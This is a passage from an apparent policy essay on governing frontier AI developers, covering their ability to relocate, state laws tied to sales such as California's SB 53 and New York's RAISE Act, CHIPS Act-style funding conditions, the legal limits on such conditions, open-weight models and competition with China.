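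The following autumn partly tested Grace's view. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it, so the leaders found it easy to agree in principle. By early December, the six companies in the White House Accord had publicly agreed on dates for audits and internal controls, but not on a limit to development. They had had only three months, and antitrust law gave them a good reason to avoid discussing limits. A deal is easier to imagine with so few decision-makers, but any one of them can still spoil it, and Grace's list leaves out Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, refused to sign the European code.

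Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that officials can follow frontier development without a huge increase in staff because so few companies do it. A body could assign several specialists to each developer, which would be impractical in an industry with 3,000 members.

### What a developer can move

A company can change its legal seat mostly by filing documents and winning a shareholder vote. SpaceX moved its seat from Delaware to Texas in 2024 without having to relocate its engineers. A developer can also easily move model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a portable drive, although sending them abroad may require an export licence.

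Developers also have a fairly free choice of where to train, because they pick a location each time they build a new site. Several developers with headquarters in California already train models elsewhere. OpenAI's first large Stargate data centre is in Texas, and xAI built its main one in Tennessee. Staff are harder to move, because many leading researchers have families and other job offers in the San Francisco area, and a rival would gladly hire those who refused to leave.

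A developer that moves abroad cannot take its customers or its finished data centres, which may have cost billions of dollars and usually depend on long contracts for local electricity. It could build new data centres abroad, but it would still need advanced chips, most of which rely on American designs. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that American export rules can also restrict sending a controlled product from one foreign country to another. Capital is somewhat more mobile, since Gulf and Japanese investors already fund American developers, but few countries could replace the American investors and lenders that developers rely on.

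A developer that threatens to leave is usually threatening to move its legal seat, some staff or its next data centre. Whether a government should worry depends on which of these its rules apply to.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Altman told journalists that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days after making the threat, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). OpenAI later signed every chapter of the EU's code.

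The quick retreat suggests Altman did not expect to carry out the threat. He had also said he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back", so he may have been trying to influence the text. It is hard to tell whether he succeeded, because many companies and governments lobbied for changes.

That spring, OpenAI had made concessions when it actually faced losing a market. Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. The regulator had demanded fairly cheap changes, so the case does not show how OpenAI would respond to an expensive order.

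Companies more often withhold a product than leave a market. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer EU users a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation, but it continued to run Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A threat to withhold a product is more credible than a threat to leave because the company loses less. Losing the product can still hurt the country, and officials who fear falling behind in AI may relax their rules to prevent that.

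OpenAI wanted to restructure as a for-profit company, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could try to stop it. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's leaders had talked about moving if the state obstructed the plan, which would put $19 billion of funding at risk. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move.

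Leaving California would not have solved OpenAI's problem. Bonta's power came from charity law, which applied because a non-profit controlled the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the eventual deal, notes that the law also covers non-profits from outside the state that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware had separate authority over OpenAI because the non-profit is incorporated there. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, then changed the plan after Delaware's attorney general and Bonta intervened.

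The memorandum confirms that the non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, and senior staff must be available to meet Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI had considered leaving California but accepted these terms, mainly because it needed something from the state. Bonta would have had less leverage over Google or Meta, which no charity controls.

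Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had also secured a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". The actual promise is weaker, because it is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and the non-profit can agree to move either headquarters after giving Bonta 21 days' notice. Bonta's emphasis on the commitment suggests that the threat to leave had some value, since OpenAI could offer to stay as a concession.

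Some companies do leave California. Elon Musk moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas in 2021 and SpaceX's in 2024. But Tesla kept its car factory in Fremont and later opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, so only part of its business left the state.

Developers have expanded into the Persian Gulf without relocating there. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. They had reasons unrelated to regulation, including plentiful energy and a government with money to invest, so this is weak evidence that developers go abroad to escape rules, but it does show that a new site can go almost anywhere with enough power. The project also needed American approval to import advanced chips, so OpenAI still depended on the US government.

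### Rules tied to sales

A government that regulates only companies headquartered in its territory gives them a reason to move. A rule that covers everyone who sells there is much harder to escape. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in annual sales in a state. Complying with the state's safety law would cost it $50 million a year, and moving its headquarters would cost $100 million once. If the law covers only companies headquartered in the state, the developer would recover the cost of moving in two years. But if the law covers everyone who sells in the state, the developer would have to give up $5 billion in sales each year to save $50 million.

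California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, comes close to this. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, regardless of where it is headquartered. The stricter duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its models into a small subsidiary. A developer above that threshold must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when making it available to others, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

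New York's RAISE Act is more explicit about territory. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *The RAISE Act* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the same scope after the March 2026 amendments. A developer with no office in New York would fall under the law if it offered a frontier model to customers there. The act takes effect in January 2027.

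DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that California's law does not specifically mention activity within the state. As written, the law is therefore harder to escape but easier to challenge in court. A developer in Texas might argue that California cannot demand reports about a model that nobody in California uses. California has a stronger case when the model is sold there. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states.

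A developer might keep its most capable model for internal research, where rules tied to sales would not apply but the model could still cause an accident. California's SB 53 covers some of this risk by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, but a developer that left California could contest that duty. New York's law covers models developed in the state, so a developer can avoid it by working elsewhere.

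A developer might leave a small country to avoid an expensive rule, but is much less likely to give up a market as large as California, New York or the EU. However, SB 53 does not directly threaten market access. Its penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which a large developer can easily afford, so a developer that cannot easily escape the law might still break it.

### The price of a month

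Money will persuade a developer to comply only if the amount exceeds the cost of complying. When a condition delays a new model, that cost is mostly lost revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At $65 billion, 30 days of revenue is about $5.3 billion.

That is an upper bound on the revenue a developer would lose during a month's delay, because it assumes customers stop paying until the new model arrives. They would keep using the current models. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the delay would cost about $530 million. But customers who switched to a rival during that month might not come back, so a developer that waited alone could eventually lose much more.

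If Congress divided the $100 million a year that the June draft bill proposed for CAISI among five developers, each would get $20 million a year. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than three hours. For Google, the grant would equal about 0.01 percent of the roughly $200 billion that its parent, Alphabet, planned for capital spending in 2026.

A grant of this size could still pay for cheap obligations. At $500,000 a person, $20 million would employ 40 specialists to report incidents or help outside evaluators use a model. But most developers can already afford these people and might refuse the money to avoid the paperwork. A small grant would have more effect on universities, independent evaluators and start-ups. The largest developers can do without federal money, unlike cities that want a new road.

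### What chipmakers accepted

The best American test of attaching conditions to funding for a few rich, mobile companies is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered companies $39 billion to build chip factories in the United States. Recipients had to promise not to significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government could demand the whole grant back from any company that broke the promise. The Commerce Department also required companies that received more than $150 million to provide childcare for their workers and to share some of any unexpectedly high profits with the government.

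The companies objected to the conditions, but most later signed. In March 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, called some of them unacceptable. The department later relaxed some of its proposed limits on investment in China. In November 2024 TSMC accepted a grant of up to $6.6 billion towards factories in Arizona that would cost more than $65 billion.

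The grant covered only about a tenth of the project's cost, but a separate tax credit covered another 25 percent of eligible investment and also came with a limit on expansion in China. Companies accepted a restriction on their activities abroad in return for a subsidy worth perhaps a third of the cost, which is more than most funding conditions achieve.

It is less certain that the restriction changed their plans. American export controls were already making it difficult to equip an advanced factory in China, and TSMC had announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the act. The conditions may have required little change from TSMC, and some of the subsidy probably paid for investment it would have made anyway.

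In August 2025 the Trump administration used unpaid grants to Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, to help pay for a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The deal cancelled the profit-sharing condition on the money Intel had already received. The Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC executives had discussed returning their subsidy if officials asked TSMC for shares too. Officials said they had no plan to ask.

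Most large AI developers are probably closer to TSMC, which could do without the subsidy, than to Intel, which needed it. But a developer that depended on constant new investment could end up in Intel's position if investors lost confidence. An AI subsidy on the scale of TSMC's grant would also be very expensive. Covering a tenth of Alphabet's 2026 capital spending would cost about $20 billion, half of the entire CHIPS manufacturing fund, for one developer in one year.

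### Benefits worth more than a grant

The government also controls things that a rich developer cannot buy. A faster connection to the electricity grid may be the most valuable. If a data centre would bring in $10 billion of revenue a year, connecting it six months earlier is worth up to $5 billion before costs. But utilities and state regulators make many of the decisions about grid connections, so a federal body could not promise one on its own. Developers can also generate their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

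Federal land can come with permits and space for power plants. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites for AI data centres, with security requirements for the companies that used them. President Trump revoked the order six months later, although his administration also offered federal sites to developers. A later president can easily remove a condition that only a president has imposed. Private land is also plentiful, so developers would accept few conditions in exchange for a federal site without fast permits or a power supply.

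Government contracts add little to a large developer's revenue. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little more than a day's revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year. Developers may value the prestige more than the money, since OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their products to federal agencies for $1 that summer. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms and remained a frontier developer.

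LawAI suggests that the government could increase the pressure by forbidding its contractors to do business with developers that ignore its safety conditions. A developer could manage without the Pentagon's business much more easily than without that of Microsoft, Amazon and every bank with a federal contract. LawAI calls this idea novel and aggressive but thinks courts would probably uphold it.

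Export licences suit mobile companies better because a developer needs them to build abroad with American chips. The Commerce Department can impose licence requirements quickly, as it did in August 2022 when it sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required licences for certain chip sales to China and Russia. A licence for a Gulf data centre could require strong protection against theft of the models there, which would make moving abroad less attractive as a way to avoid security rules. Such licence conditions would have little effect on a developer that built only in the United States.

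Protection from lawsuits would cost the Treasury almost nothing. Under Ball's proposal, a developer could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check that the developer took more care than the law normally requires. In return, people could not sue the developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model. Several of these bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them competing to offer the easiest inspection. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes this kind of oversight.

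An offer of protection from lawsuits could appeal even to a developer that had moved away, because people can generally sue where the harm happened. For a developer with a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $50 billion lawsuit, protection would be worth about $1 billion a year, far more than any likely grant. But nobody knows how often courts will hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes. The protection is worth little if they seldom do. If they often do, its value to developers comes from compensation that victims lose, and developers have one less reason to be careful.

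A coordination body controls none of these benefits by default, so Congress would have to make the body's certificate a condition of receiving them.

### Legal limits on conditions

The president can attach some conditions to federal contracts without a new law. The Procurement Act lets him set purchasing policy, and courts generally require only a "reasonably close nexus" between his order and economical, efficient purchasing, according to LawAI. LawAI considers this test lenient and thinks a safety condition on AI contracts would probably pass it.

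That may be too optimistic. Several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the same act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A rule that AI sold to the government must work safely is closely connected to purchasing, but a rule about every model the developer trains is much less so. A ban on dealing with other companies would be even harder to defend. The power to set conditions on grants belongs mainly to Congress, so a coordination body would need clear wording in a statute.

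The conditions Congress can attach to funding are also limited. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS abroad. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. A grant for safety research could therefore require a developer to publish the results, but probably could not require it to endorse the government's views on AI.

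Trade secrets raise another difficulty. The Court held in 1984 that the government could require pesticide companies to hand over secret data in return for permission to sell their products, as long as they knew in advance how officials might use the data. In 2015 it refused to extend this reasoning to raisins, holding that the government could not take part of a farmer's crop as a condition of selling the rest, because permission to sell a harmless food is not a special benefit. Developers would presumably argue that their models are like raisins, but after the break-ins of summer 2026 a court might find them more like pesticides.

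### Developers outside the body

A body that recruited every current frontier developer could still miss developers that emerge later. Ball estimates that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. Many more companies could then afford to train it, including some the body didn't know about.

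A small body can still be useful. Ball argues that overseeing the leaders gives the government a preview of what many others will soon be able to do. If the body learned that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it might have about a year to prepare hospitals and DNA suppliers before the ability became widely available.

The law must specify when a new developer has to join. Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models, because a fixed threshold for training computation eventually covers ordinary models from small companies. But a test based on company size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and told a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. According to DLA Piper, the original text of New York's law also covered some models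 that learned from a frontier model in training, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

A developer gives up control of an open-weight model when it publishes the weights. Ball notes that the developer often cannot monitor how people use the model, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risks, but he expected this could change. Because nobody can recall these models once they are published, delaying their release is particularly useful.

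California's law does not exempt developers who publish their models' weights, because it counts a model as deployed once others can use, copy or modify it. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. DeepSeek's V3, the cheap Chinese model of late 2024, apparently used about 3 percent of that. A Chinese developer whose model exceeded the limit could also ignore a Californian fine if it had no staff or property in the United States. The state would have more success with American cloud companies that offer the model to customers, if the law gave them duties as well.

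Chinese developers also limit how long American developers can slow down without losing their lead. Suppose the Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep working at the same speed, while the Americans work at half speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the Chinese developers catch up in 18 months. If the Americans stop completely, they catch up in nine months. Catching up could take longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

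American developers might still gain from slowing down if the extra months let them make their own models safer, but they would have no good way to punish a developer that kept going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that part of a group can benefit from acting alone, but it cannot punish the others by stopping without harming itself. They could threaten to resume racing, but this would bring back the danger they had slowed down to avoid.

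Grace thinks even this obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because China's leader also has reasons to avoid a technology that endangers his own country. The American government could offer to limit its own developers if he limited China's, or tighten chip controls if he refused. An American coordination body could prepare the technical terms of such a deal, but only the two governments could make it.
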